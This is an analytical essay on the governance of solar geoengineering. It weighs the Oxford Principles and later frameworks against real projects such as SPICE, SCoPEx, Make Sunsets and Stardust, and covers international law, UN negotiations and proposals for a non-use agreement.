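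Rayner and colleagues accept that openness can help people with bad intentions, and discuss a 2012 dispute over two papers on a mutated form of bird flu. An American biosecurity board first wanted key details removed, in case terrorists used them, but later supported publishing revised versions with the full methods and results. Rayner and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to restrict information must justify it, which leaves some room for exceptions to the ban on secrecy.

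The rule that results should be published seems right for SAI. Published climate research would give a lone actor only modest help, because the aircraft are the hard part. Secrecy could do much more harm, because sharing evidence is the most obvious remedy for the unilateralist's curse, and a government that suspected its rival of hiding results might start its own programme. But a government seeking a strategic advantage would be the most eager to claim an exception to the rule, and the principles give nobody the power to refuse it.

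### Who checks the researchers?

Under the fourth principle, a body independent of the researchers should assess the effects of their work. If those effects could cross borders, a regional or international body should assess them. The assessment should cover environmental effects as well as social and economic ones, including lock-in, where the money and careers invested in a technology make it hard to abandon.

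Rayner and colleagues pass on a suggestion from David Keith and others to have a "blue team" develop the technology while a "red team" looks for flaws. Computer security experts and armed forces already work this way.

Rayner and colleagues don't say whether the assessors should include lay people, which effects they should count, or how much investigation is enough before the research can go ahead. The last omission is the most awkward when delay is harmful, because people tend to blame a reviewer for approving something that goes wrong but hardly ever for holding up something that would have gone well. Reviewers therefore have an incentive to keep asking for more studies. The principle also requires an assessment of what the research might do, but not of what might happen without it. Requiring both would be a simple improvement.

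### Governance before deployment

Under the fifth principle, any decision about deployment should wait until "robust governance structures" are in place, and these should use existing rules and institutions wherever possible. For methods whose effects cross borders, Rayner and colleagues think countries might need to sign new treaties or reform global institutions.

"The Oxford Principles" acknowledges that the line between research and deployment is fuzzy. A test that shows whether a method works might have to be so large and last so long that it would amount to deployment. If terrible floods happened during the test, people would probably blame the test.

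The 2013 paper adds two demands that weren't in the original memorandum: a right to appeal against decisions, and a mechanism for compensating anyone whom deployment makes worse off.

These are the hardest demands for a lone actor to meet. A state could publish its research, pay for an independent assessment, consult its neighbours, and then do what it had intended all along. But it couldn't offer a meaningful appeal unless it let an outside body overrule it, and then it would no longer really be acting alone.

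Compensation is difficult for everyone because it is hard to tell which droughts SAI has caused. One way round this would be to pay for every severe drought in a region at risk, whatever the cause. That would be expensive, but a farmer in the Sahel would not have to prove that SAI caused a drought, which climate scientists can't do either.

### Stage gates

Rayner and colleagues propose applying the principles through stage gates, reviews that a project must pass before it moves to its next, larger step. The steps run from the first idea through computer simulations, laboratory experiments, outdoor experiments and field trials to any deployment.

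Before each step, the researchers would write a protocol explaining how they would follow each of the five principles. At this stage gate, a competent outside body would question them about the protocol and, unlike an advisory panel, could withhold approval until it was satisfied. The body could also insist on changes that reduce the risk, and could help arrange who would pay for any damage.

The choice of reviewers would depend on the stakes. A university ethics committee might be enough for a computer model, while an outdoor experiment might need a public funding body or a special panel. If an experiment could have effects across borders, the review should include representatives of every country it might affect.

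Going step by step addresses a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, nobody knows how it will turn out, and by the time people do know, it is often too entrenched to change without great disruption. Stage gates let people decide again after each step, when they know more and can still stop easily. Warning signs that a technology will be especially hard to reverse include heavy investment, long lead times, hubristic claims about performance, and uncontrolled release into the environment, which SAI involves by design.

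Rayner and colleagues say the stage-gate method worked well on SPICE, a British project that planned a small outdoor test. The method would be harder to apply to a government determined to cool the planet, because a stage gate stops only those who need someone else's money or permission.

It also works best when a project grows in obvious steps. If an SAI programme grew gradually, somebody would have to set the review points in advance, perhaps at every 0.1 °C of cooling.

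SRM360's *Can Formal SRM Governance Be Built From Informal Principles?* warns of the opposite danger, that stage gates can become a moratorium in practice unless their criteria are clearly specified. This is a serious defect if inaction is harmful. Reviewers should have a deadline and should have to give reasons for refusals as well as approvals.

### Are the principles too vague?

A *Nature* editorial complained in 2012 that the Oxford Principles gave no guidance on what to do. Rayner and colleagues reply that the principles are vague on purpose, because geoengineering covers everything from capturing carbon dioxide to spraying aerosols, and one detailed set of rules couldn't suit it all. They compare the principles to the rule against medical negligence. Nobody can list in advance every way a doctor might be negligent, but most people would be worried if there were no rule against it.

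They also point to the Belmont Principles, which have guided American medical research since 1979. There are only three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. They say the US government never formally endorsed these principles. Yet the boards that approve medical studies refer to them constantly.

Vague principles can work for research, but the Belmont Principles have influence largely because institutional review boards can stop a study. No board can stop a state from deploying stratospheric aerosol injection, so a determined government could interpret vague principles as it liked.

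Weitzman also calls principles of this kind "too vague". His complaint is about who makes the final decision. Under the second principle, SAI would probably need global agreement, but the principle doesn't specify whether this means every country, most countries or most people, or what should happen if they disagree. Rayner and colleagues write that it is neither possible nor desirable to settle in advance whether any group should have a veto over a field test.

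The Oxford Principles don't specify a decision procedure, which is probably right for small experiments, because a town near a test site and the members of the United Nations shouldn't have to use the same one. For deployment, though, this is the principles' biggest gap. Countries that wanted very different temperatures could all sincerely support participation, openness and independent review, and still have no way to choose between 0 and 2 °C of cooling.

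Weitzman's voting rule would add a numerical threshold for approval to the Oxford Principles, but it doesn't require anybody to publish or check the research that voters would rely on. The two would work better together than either would alone.

### What happens in an emergency?

None of the five principles makes an exception for emergencies. This is odd, because the preamble to the memorandum by Rayner and colleagues describes a possible near future in which emission cuts have failed and the world needs "urgent action" to prevent a catastrophe. They propose to prepare by doing the research early and having governance in place before anyone has to decide.

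The fifth principle is sensible advice, but it doesn't cover what to do when countries haven't followed it. Suppose a series of deadly heatwaves arrives and countries still haven't agreed on any institutions. Read strictly, the principle would forbid SAI no matter how many people were dying. A powerful country that disliked SAI could also block it indefinitely just by refusing to help set up the institutions.

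But an exception would be open to the abuse Gardiner warned about. If a government could declare its own emergency, it could exempt itself from the principles.

It would be better to agree on a narrow emergency procedure beforehand. The state that wants to fly the aircraft shouldn't be the one to declare the emergency. The cooling should be small enough to stop safely, and permission should expire after a few years unless a wider group of countries renews it. The memorandum allows for something like this, since it says that principles written for research may need adapting for decisions about deployment.

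### The Asilomar recommendations

In March 2010, scientists and policy experts met at Asilomar, where microbiologists had held their 1975 conference, to discuss rules for geoengineering research. According to *The Economist*, the 2010 meeting "generally endorsed" the Oxford Principles.

Its report came out that November. KQED's *Geoengineering Report* (2010) describes it as a 40-page call for caution, humility and international cooperation, with five recommendations that mostly concern transparency. The five are research that serves the collective benefit, clear responsibility and liability, openness, repeated evaluation, and public involvement and consent.

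The Asilomar list is very close to the Oxford list, which the Asilomar organisers said they had drawn on. The main difference is that the Asilomar list gives a prominent place to liability, which the Oxford memorandum doesn't mention. Neither list specifies who would finally authorise deployment.

### The Tollgate Principles

Gardiner and Fragnière (2018) challenge the Oxford Principles more fundamentally in *The Tollgate Principles for the Governance of Geoengineering*, which sets out conditions that anyone must meet to pursue geoengineering ethically. Unlike *Nature*, they accept that principles can be abstract, but they object that the Oxford Principles are mostly about procedure and don't cover justice, respect and legitimacy well enough.

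They particularly dislike the phrase "public good". In ordinary speech it might mean something the public should control. Economists use it for something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. The usual example is a lighthouse.

Cooling from SAI has both of these features, but the comparison with a lighthouse is misleading because some countries may not want the cooling, whereas every sailor wants to see the rocks. Public goods also usually suffer from free riders, who benefit without contributing, while the danger with SAI is a free driver, a country that can cool the planet more than others want.

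The first two Tollgate Principles replace this wording with a call to govern geoengineering on behalf of the "global, intergenerational and ecological public", which includes future people and the natural world. Wallimann-Helmer (2018), in *Caution in Defining the Public for Legitimate Geoengineering Governance*, raises two problems with this. First, the affected public depends on the method, since painting roofs white affects far fewer people than SAI does. Second, future people and animals can't choose their representatives or hold them to account. Someone alive today would have to choose for them and would probably pick people with the right moral views, whereas in a democracy anyone should be able to become a representative, whatever their values.

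It also isn't clear how a representative of future generations should vote, since both warming and SAI would burden them. Giving future generations a seat might make the debate more honest but no easier to resolve.

Wallimann-Helmer agrees that participation is essential. For technical and security reasons, nobody can spread the risks of geoengineering fairly, so the people who bear them should at least help to decide. They should also help to decide what would count as compensation, since money can't replace a lost way of life.

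Gardiner and Obst (2026) continue the debate in *Beware the Toll dodgers*, defending the Tollgate Principles against several critics, including one who had warned against "toll keepers". They worry more about people who would dismiss ethical principles.

It is fair to demand substantive rules as well as procedural ones, because a flawless procedure could still produce a cruel decision. But the image of a tollgate has a weakness when inaction is harmful, because it sets conditions on geoengineering but none on letting the planet warm. A decision to refuse geoengineering should face the same questions about justice and legitimacy, since the people who make it impose the harm of warming on everyone else.

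### The American Geophysical Union's framework

In October 2024 the American Geophysical Union (AGU), the world's largest association of Earth and space scientists, published an ethical framework for research on all kinds of climate intervention. An earlier draft, *Ethical Framework Principles for Climate Intervention Research*, named the Oxford, Asilomar and Tollgate documents as models and said that its supporters weren't advocating the use of these technologies.

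As AGU's *Ethical framework aims to counter risks of geoengineering research* (2024) explains, the final version also has five principles, which cover responsible research, climate justice, public participation, transparency and governance. It is stricter than the Oxford Principles in several ways:

- Researchers must not present their work as an alternative to cutting emissions, and must consider what would happen if someone used the technology at scale.
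- They should ask whether the work would shift climate harms from one group to another.
- They should obtain the free, prior and informed consent of any Indigenous Peoples likely to be affected, whereas the Oxford Principles say only that consent is ideal.
- If a technology has significant risks, funders should require an independent body to approve the research before it begins.

The consent rule is reasonable for a local experiment. If it were applied to a test large enough to affect the whole climate, it could give every Indigenous people in the world a veto, and one mistaken refusal could block a good project. That doesn't make the rule wrong, but it was written for research and wouldn't transfer easily to deployment.

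In Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research*, Duncan McLaren, who helped write the framework, says he thinks its most important step is to recognise that modelling and laboratory work can carry political risks too. Even a computer simulation might encourage governments to delay emission cuts. Earlier rules had concentrated on the physical dangers of outdoor experiments. He also worries that a respectable framework could make geoengineering seem normal. He expects companies such as Make Sunsets to care more about customers and investors than about research ethics, and thinks applying the standards widely will probably take an agreement between governments.

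The AGU consulted much more widely than the five academics had in 2009. According to *Geoengineering*, an article for the World Economic Forum, the consultation included people from 45 countries and 80 non-governmental organisations. But all 11 named contributors worked in North America or Europe, although the advisory board had members from countries such as Togo, Fiji and Bangladesh.

### Where the rules agree

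SRM360's comparison covers ten sets of rules published between 2009 and 2022, including Oxford, Asilomar and Tollgate but not the AGU framework. It identifies 29 norms, 11 of which appear in all ten sets.

The overlap among these ten sets of rules is less impressive than it sounds, because later groups read and borrowed from earlier ones rather than judging independently. Most of the writers worked in rich countries. The comparison also leaves out a proposal for an international agreement never to use solar geoengineering, because its supporters don't believe good governance is possible.

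The sets also agree less on harder questions. All ten call for public participation, but only six call for it in approving projects, and none specifies who must be consulted, or when and how. Only four support a moratorium of some kind. More recently, the Climate Overshoot Commission has called for a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, as *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* reports. A ban on deployment would have little downside today, because nobody has the aircraft. The downside would be greater later if countries found it easier to keep the ban than to agree on a replacement.

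All these rules are voluntary. DSG, an alliance that promotes fair deliberation about solar geoengineering, has helped set up a platform where institutions can show publicly that they follow the shared norms. DSG says these norms are widely recognised but implementation is lacking.

The table shows how many of the ten sets include each of the main norms. Leaving a norm out doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it.

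| Norm | Sets that include it |
|---|---|
| Govern research as well as deployment | 10 |
| Make information about research public | 10 |
| Let the public participate in some way | 10 |
| Monitor and review the effects | 10 |
| Don't let research weaken emission cuts | 10 |
| Have a way to respond to damage | 9 |
| Guard against harmful commercial influence | 9 |
| Cooperate internationally | 9 |
| Use stage gates | 8 |
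| Plan points at which to end a project | 6 |
| Have a way to settle disputes | 6 |
| Let the public take part in approving projects | 6 |
| Engage with Indigenous groups and rights holders | 5 |
| Impose a moratorium | 4 |

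## How did these rules fare when real projects began?

The first practical test of the Oxford Principles came within two years, when British researchers wanted to spray water from a long hose. Several other groups have planned outdoor experiments since then, some with elaborate oversight and some with none. All of these experiments were far too small to affect the climate.

### SPICE

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a project at several British universities, funded by the public research councils. Most of it was modelling and laboratory work. In the planned outdoor test, a helium balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose above a disused airfield in Norfolk, and a pump would push about 150 litres of water up it. The engineers wanted to see how the hose behaved in the wind, because one twenty times as long might some day carry particles to the stratosphere.

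The water couldn't have hurt anyone, but the research councils put the test through a stage gate. In June 2011 an independent panel accepted that the test was safe and legal, but wanted the team to do more to explain its purpose, think through where the research might lead, and find out what the public thought. That September the councils postponed the test to allow time for this, while dozens of campaign groups demanded that they cancel it.

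In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called the test off. He cited the lack of rules for this kind of research, and also a patent application. Two people involved in SPICE had applied to patent a similar delivery system before the project began, and the rest of the team found out only later.

The stage gate partly deserves the praise Rayner and colleagues gave it. The panel found real gaps, and the team had to take them seriously because the councils controlled the money. But the review missed the patent. Given the first Oxford principle, somebody should have asked about patents at the start.

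### SCoPEx

Harvard researchers proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014. A balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate (the main ingredient of chalk) into the stratosphere, less material than a typical plane flight releases, and instruments would record how the air's chemistry changed.

*The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes what happened next. Shuchi Talati founded DSG and sat on the independent committee that Harvard set up in 2019, five years into the project, to advise on safety, law, openness and public engagement.

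In 2021 the team planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Saami people in four countries, protested that the researchers had arranged the flight without talking to them. The committee advised against going ahead, and the team called off the flight. It considered moving to the United States, but Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

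SCoPEx followed the rule about independent assessment but was late to follow the one about consultation. The Saami heard about the plan only after it had a launch site. Earlier consultation might not have changed the result, though, since they also objected to the technology the research could lead to. The Oxford Principles don't settle whether such objections should count, but in Sweden those objections helped stop a flight that would have released nothing.

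### Alameda

In 2024 a team led by the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier moored in Alameda, California. The team was studying how to brighten ocean clouds, and it expected to use less than 100 tons of salt a year.

The organisers checked that the experiment was legal but didn't consult the public before they started. Local officials and residents learned its full scope only after it had begun and the news media had covered it. The city council paused the experiment and later stopped it, although independent studies had found no danger to health or the environment.

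Keeping quiet didn't work either. The Alameda team broke the disclosure and consultation rules that SCoPEx had tried to follow, and the city shut the experiment down within months.

### Make Sunsets

Luke Iseman made his first two launches in Baja California, Mexico, in 2022. He filled weather balloons with helium and a few grams of sulphur dioxide and released them without permission. He had no instruments to check whether the balloons reached the stratosphere.

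In January 2023, a few weeks after the launches made the news, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments. It complained that nobody had notified the government or nearby communities. Make Sunsets moved its launches to Nevada. American law required the company to report the launches, but not to get approval for their effect on the climate. In April 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded to know what the company was releasing and where.

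That didn't put the company out of business. In September 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) described the company as still launching balloons and selling credits. A lack of money may close it even though regulators didn't. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that the company had enough cash for 13 months.

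Make Sunsets openly advertises its launches, but it skipped consultation and independent review. According to Poulin, specialists largely oppose the company because they think it discredits more responsible research. The ban Mexico announced would apply to careful scientists as well as Iseman.

### Stardust

Stardust Solutions is a much more serious business. Three Israeli physicists founded it in 2023. Two of them had worked as nuclear physicists for their government. The company has raised $75 million, including $60 million in a round led by the investment firm Lowercarbon Capital in October 2025. It is developing a reflective particle, a system for spreading it from aircraft and a way to monitor it, and it wants governments as customers. In *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, Hiar (2026) cites a 2023 presentation to investors in which Stardust projected "global full-scale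 deployment" as soon as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

The company disclosed little in its first three years. Scientists had to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its technology. Politico's *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* revealed that the company had also been lobbying American lawmakers without disclosing it.

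Stardust did ask for advice on governance. In 2024 it hired Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official, who insisted on making his report public and gave away his $15,000 fee. Pasztor, in *Governance Recommendations for the For-Profit SAI Startup “Stardust*, says he told the company to:

- support a de facto moratorium on deployment until people know more about the risks
- appoint an advisory group with a range of views
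- publish a code of conduct
- make its patents available to governments that decide to use the technology.

In April 2026 Stardust published revised guiding principles, which it called "a voluntary code of conduct", and a white paper on safety by Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026). In an email announcing them, the company invited the public to hold it accountable (Stardust, 2026).

Critics did so immediately. SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans* quotes Marianna Linz, head of research at the non-profit organisation Reflective, who said the company was "in clear violation" of its own principles because it claimed to be transparent but hadn't shared any specifics. DSG's *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* adds that Stardust wrote its rules after it had started developing and testing the technology. (It had drafted an earlier code with Pasztor in 2024,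 but by then the company was already a year old.)

Some of this criticism is now out of date. In May 2026 Stardust revealed that its particles are spheres of amorphous silica, half a micrometre across. It also posted six papers, not yet peer-reviewed, most of them written with university researchers. The remaining objection is that Stardust both writes the standards and judges whether it has met them. Because it profits only if governments buy cooling, it shouldn't be the one to certify that cooling is safe.

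It is also hard to tell what Stardust has done outdoors. Linz mentioned contained outdoor experiments that were supposed to begin in April 2026. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, from a group that campaigns against the technology, says the company planned to release particles from aircraft at about 18 km, in a place it hadn't disclosed. Poulin says it is unclear whether any outdoor tests have taken place. The Oxford Principles call for this kind of information to be made public.

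The company's leaders say they would allow the technology to be used only if a national government decided that it was safe and necessary. This would still allow unilateral deployment, because one government could decide for everyone. Pasztor had recommended leaving the decision to governments "ideally through some intergovernmental process". Without such a process, the company's promise does not restrain a free driver who buys the technology.

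A ready-made system could also let more countries start a programme, since a buyer wouldn't have to develop its own. But Erin Sikorsky, a former American intelligence official, told Hiar that the United States and China could stop a deployment if they wanted to. Horton and colleagues concluded the same.

Investors may not want to wait for any of this. In *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*, Temple quotes the economist Gernot Wagner's warning that venture capital could "drive the timelines". Patents are now a key part of the business plan of the field's best-funded company, although a patent application helped end a hose test in 2012.

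### Who is writing about particles?

Stardust's staff have written some of the main arguments for engineered particles. Everyone who wrote the white paper on safety works there, as do three of the four people who wrote *From Particles to Policy*, which proposed tagging the particles. The fourth, Matthew Waxman, is a law professor at Columbia University. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir 2026), which the same four people wrote for the website Lawfare in December 2026, argues that engineered particles can help to build the measurement tools that any decision would need.

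They could be right, because if countries could measure how much sunlight the particles reflected, they could check whether a programme kept to its agreed limits without first settling who caused which drought. The paper also calls deployment premature, and it lists the authors' affiliations on its first page.

But manufacturers can't put a factory tag on droplets that form in the stratosphere from sulphur dioxide. If governments required every particle to be traceable, they would rule out sulphur, which is cheap and owned by nobody, in favour of the kind of product that Stardust wants to patent. The case for measuring the cooling is stronger than the case for tags, because measurement depends less on what the particles are made of. For example, satellites measured the extra sunlight that Pinatubo's droplets reflected in 1991.

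Much of the published criticism of Stardust comes from Talati or her organisation, DSG, and they have interests too. Talati sits on the oversight committee of a British research programme. DSG has its own governance platform to promote, which gives it a reason to find self-governance inadequate, though that doesn't make its criticism wrong.

### Britain tries again

Talati's committee oversees the work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government launched in 2023. ARIA is spending £56.8 million to find out whether methods of cooling the climate could ever be practical, safe and governable. It has funded 22 projects, five of which include small outdoor experiments. Only one of the five will send anything to the stratosphere, and it will release nothing there.

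Like SPICE and SCoPEx, the programme has attracted opposition. Some prominent scientists have criticised ARIA for supporting this research at all. ARIA's reply to an information request (ARIA, 2026) includes a complaint from someone who wrote that they "do not consent to geoengineering activities conducted above my head". Iseman made the same complaint about global warming. ARIA replied to a similar letter that it was not funding deployment, and that none of its experiments would noticeably affect the weather or release toxic material.

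That is a fair answer about physical risk, but it won't satisfy people who object to where the research is heading. Still, the programme was running in September 2026, with public money and an independent committee. The programme's weakness is that the committee has no say over research ARIA doesn't fund.

### The meeting in Iceland

In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate interventions in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the meeting as a hesitant debut for a field that was taboo until recently. Advanced Research for Climate Emergencies (ARC), part of the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, organised it. ARC's director, Joshua Elliott, told Heatmap that the world had passed every threshold at which the existing approach to climate change could have worked.

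The organisers hoped to agree on shared priorities. According to SRM360's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit 2026*, they also wanted to expand the field's funding and workforce "by orders of magnitude" by 2035.

ARC's *The Global Risk and Stabilization Summit* says the meeting was meant to include Indigenous leaders and organisations from poorer countries, and offered them travel funding. DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, by two attendees, reports that participants from the Global South and climate-vulnerable communities were only a small share of the audience. It also says some participants pushed for the field to move faster with fewer constraints.

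None of the published principles forbids a private conference, and nobody in Reykjavik could authorise deployment. But funders who agree on priorities there can influence which experiments people propose later. By the time a community hears about an experiment, as the Saami did, many of the choices may already have been made.

### A roadmap with two gates

A month before the meeting, Reflective, which exists to speed up research on SAI, published its *SAI Research Roadmap*, a plan for deciding whether anyone could ever use the technology responsibly. The plan covers 45 research activities in four phases, modelled on clinical trials.

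| Phase | Main work | Time | Cost | Gate before it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory studies and existing observations | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | No |
| 1 | Small outdoor releases, to see how droplets form and grow | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | No |
| 2 | A larger, sustained release, to see how winds spread the droplets | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | Yes |
| 3 | Gradual cooling, with constant monitoring | Ongoing | Not yet estimated | Yes |

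*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) sets three conditions for research to pass a gate. Projections must have become meaningfully more precise, they must show at least one way of using SAI that would reduce climate risks, and the next phase must be able to answer questions that still matter, with the systems in place to run it responsibly. If any condition is not met, researchers repeat the work or stop.

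The plan addresses a real gap in knowledge. Climate models disagree by a factor of about two on how much cooling a tonne of sulphur would produce. About 40% of the disagreement comes from how the particles form and grow, which nobody has measured in a deliberate release. Reflective estimates that the uncertainty would fall by about a quarter in Phase 1 and by about two thirds in total by the end of Phase 2.

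But there is no gate between Phase 0 and Phase 1, when the research first moves outdoors. Rayner and colleagues wanted a review at that step, and SPICE and SCoPEx both ran into trouble there. Phase 1 would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total, around a millionth of what 1 °C of cooling would take each year but thousands of times more than SCoPEx would have released. If SCoPEx needed an advisory committee for a few kilograms of chalk, Phase 1 should need at least as much review.

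The gates also test only the evidence. Reflective says that its roadmap isn't a governance framework, that independent stakeholders should agree on the final criteria, and that it won't decide for itself whether research has passed. This is better than Stardust's approach, but it depends on a body of independent judges that doesn't exist yet.

The research would take at least ten years and $370 million, and the upper estimates add up to 22 years and about $1.4 billion. Even on the fastest schedule, nobody would be ready to make a well-informed decision until 2036. In Stardust's old investor presentation, full-scale deployment was to start in 2035.

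### Did the rules fail?

SPICE and SCoPEx accepted outside review, and neither made a test flight. Make Sunsets, which ignored the rules, and Stardust, which wrote its own rules, are both still operating.

There are exceptions. The Alameda team consulted nobody and was stopped, while ARIA has accepted public oversight and is still going. A publicly funded programme in Australia has sprayed seawater droplets near the Great Barrier Reef to brighten clouds. There are too few cases to show a reliable pattern, and they are not a fair sample, because a secret project that gave up would probably never appear in the record.

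Some evidence does suggest the rules are at fault. They gave opponents several chances to object but never specified how much consultation was enough. SCoPEx's own committee concluded that devising governance for each experiment was immensely difficult. Following the rules also makes a project easier to attack. ARIA has to answer information requests about tests that release nothing harmful, while Stardust got little public attention until recently. Talati reports that some scientists are now considering whether to be less open. If they become less open, the rules will have reduced the transparency they were meant to increase.

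Stopping experiments has costs of its own when inaction is harmful. Twelve years after Harvard researchers proposed SCoPEx, models still disagree about how particles behave in the stratosphere. (SCoPEx would have helped only a little with sulphur, since its main material was calcium carbonate.)

The other reading is that the rules were reasonable but nobody enforced them on everyone. They worked when somebody controlled something the researchers needed. The research councils controlled SPICE's funding, and the city of Alameda could close the site. Harvard had promised to listen to its committee. Make Sunsets needed only balloons, gas and customers, and Stardust needed only investors, so neither had to satisfy anyone who cared about the Oxford Principles. The platform DSG describes in *The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform* wouldn't change this, because it is voluntary and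 would mainly attract researchers who already want to behave well.

It is also possible that nothing failed. Asking people for approval is worthwhile only if they can refuse. Watson had decent reasons for cancelling the SPICE test, and nobody has yet cooled the planet without permission, so the rules about deployment remain untested. Opponents of the technology are not surprised that a company has appeared. In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, Bruggink, Low and colleagues ask why advocates are surprised. In their view, the mistake was to encourage the field at all.

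Weak enforcement explains more of the record than bad rules do, because similar principles had an effect where somebody could withhold money or a site and almost no effect elsewhere. But researchers also didn't know what they had to do to get approval, and stricter enforcement alone would make that problem worse. A government could fix both problems by requiring a licence for every outdoor release, public or private, with published criteria and a deadline for the decision. Stardust and Harvard would then have to meet the same criteria and could tell whether they had met them.

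Even a good licensing system would stop at the border. When Mexico objected to Iseman's balloons, he took them to Nevada.

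## How many people or states must agree before deployment?

A government with a fleet of suitable aircraft could fly from its own territory, and international law doesn't clearly require it to get anyone else's agreement. Unlike Iseman, it wouldn't have to move its launches when somebody objected.

### What the law requires now

The most relevant rule is the duty to prevent transboundary harm. A state must not let activities under its control do significant damage to other countries. The rule goes back to an arbitration that ended in 1941, about a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged crops in the United States.

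In practice, international law mostly requires states to make an effort to prevent harm to other countries. *Does international law prevent SAI deployment?*, a factsheet from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains that a state planning stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would have to assess the effects, consult the countries it might harm and try to reduce the damage, but wouldn't need their consent. If it skipped these steps, other countries could demand that it stop or pay compensation, but they would struggle to prove that SAI had harmed them.

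In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' duties regarding climate change. According to *Precaution Means Non-Use*, a statement from the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, an academic campaign for an international ban, the court confirmed that the duty to prevent environmental harm binds every state and that precaution should guide how states apply the law. But the UN had asked the court about greenhouse gas emissions, and advisory opinions aren't binding. A government could also cite the opinion in favor of SAI, arguing that if states must protect each other from climate harm, SAI is a way to do so.

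Several treaties come close to the subject, but each leaves a gap.

| Agreement | What it does | Why it doesn't stop SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity, 2010 decision | Asks countries to hold off on geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is adequate science, risk assessment and governance | The decision isn't binding, and the United States never joined the convention |
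| Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) | Bans hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | It allows peaceful uses, and only 78 states have joined |
| London Protocol | Controls dumping at sea and restricts ocean fertilisation | SAI aircraft would release their gas into the stratosphere |
| Montreal Protocol | Controls chemicals that destroy ozone | It doesn't list sulphur dioxide, though its members could add it |

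Countries can't block deployment by controlling their airspace either. It extends only 12 nautical miles out to sea, so aircraft could release the gas over the open ocean and let the winds spread it.

International law generally lets a state do whatever no rule forbids. If governments can't agree on a rule, anyone able to use stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) may go ahead, so deadlock doesn't protect people who object to SAI.

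The clearest bans so far are US state laws, passed by Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Geoengineering News (2026), in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)*, reports that Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed a similar bill, calling it a response to a "non-existent problem". State bans can stop a balloon company or a university experiment, but they can't keep out aerosol released elsewhere and probably couldn't stop the federal government.

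### What happened when every country had to agree

The UN Environment Assembly, which is open to all 193 UN members, tries to work by consensus. In 2019 Switzerland asked it to assess geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal after the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. Switzerland tried again in February 2024, asking for a group of experts to report on existing knowledge of solar geoengineering.

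In *A paradigm shift?*, Biermann and Gupta describe three main camps. African countries, led by Djibouti, wanted any assessment to cover only the risks, and wanted the text to mention African ministers' call for a global agreement not to use the technology. The United States, supported by Saudi Arabia, wanted to include possible benefits and leave the work to an existing network of climate scientists. The European Union was somewhere in the middle.

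The Swiss proposal shrank during the talks until it called only for a paper on options for setting up a collection of existing information. In *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*, McLaren (2024), who watched the talks, says even this divided the delegates. The African group thought the wording seemed to approve new "activities", while the Americans didn't want to collect governments' views before the scientific information was ready. Switzerland again withdrew its proposal. Hassan and Thompson (2025) report in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* that nobody proposed a resolution on the subject at the next UN Environment Assembly, in December 2025.

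These governments couldn't agree on whether to collect documents, so the same process is unlikely to produce either permission to use SAI or a ban on it. McLaren thought the major powers were keeping their options open, though he didn't think they wanted to deploy SAI. The talks required unanimity before anyone could restrict SAI, which favours those who might want to use it, whereas requiring unanimity before anyone could use it would favour those who object.

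### A ban

Some academics think governments should agree never to use solar geoengineering. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and others launched the campaign for a non-use agreement. Governments that signed would promise not to:

- fund the development of the technology
- allow outdoor experiments
- grant patents on it
- deploy it, even if somebody else had developed it
- support it as a policy option in international bodies.

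Ordinary climate research would continue.

More than 600 academics and 2,000 civil society groups support a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Statements of Public Agencies* also lists the European Parliament, which called for such an agreement in 2023, and Germany's environment agency, which did so in 2024. African environment ministers repeated their own call in July 2025. In the campaign's *African Ministers Call for a Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, Aarti Gupta, who helped start the campaign, counts close to sixty Global South countries that have spoken out against the technology. Most are African states, which she includes because of the ministers' joint decision.

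One objection is that a ban also decides for everyone, including people whom cooling would save. In a forum discussion of a paper on why people oppose solar geoengineering, climate scientist Michael MacCracken complained that few critics accept responsibility for what will happen if nobody intervenes (discussion begun by Simmens 2026, in *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies*). The Centre for Future Generations likewise thinks that risk assessments rarely give enough weight to the harms of inaction.

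Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that many of the countries cooling is supposed to help don't want it. Fiji, Vanuatu and Pakistan, all very exposed to climate change, broadly supported the African position in 2024. Anyone who justifies SAI by appealing to the global poor should take this seriously, and it makes a ban look much less like something rich countries would impose on poor ones.

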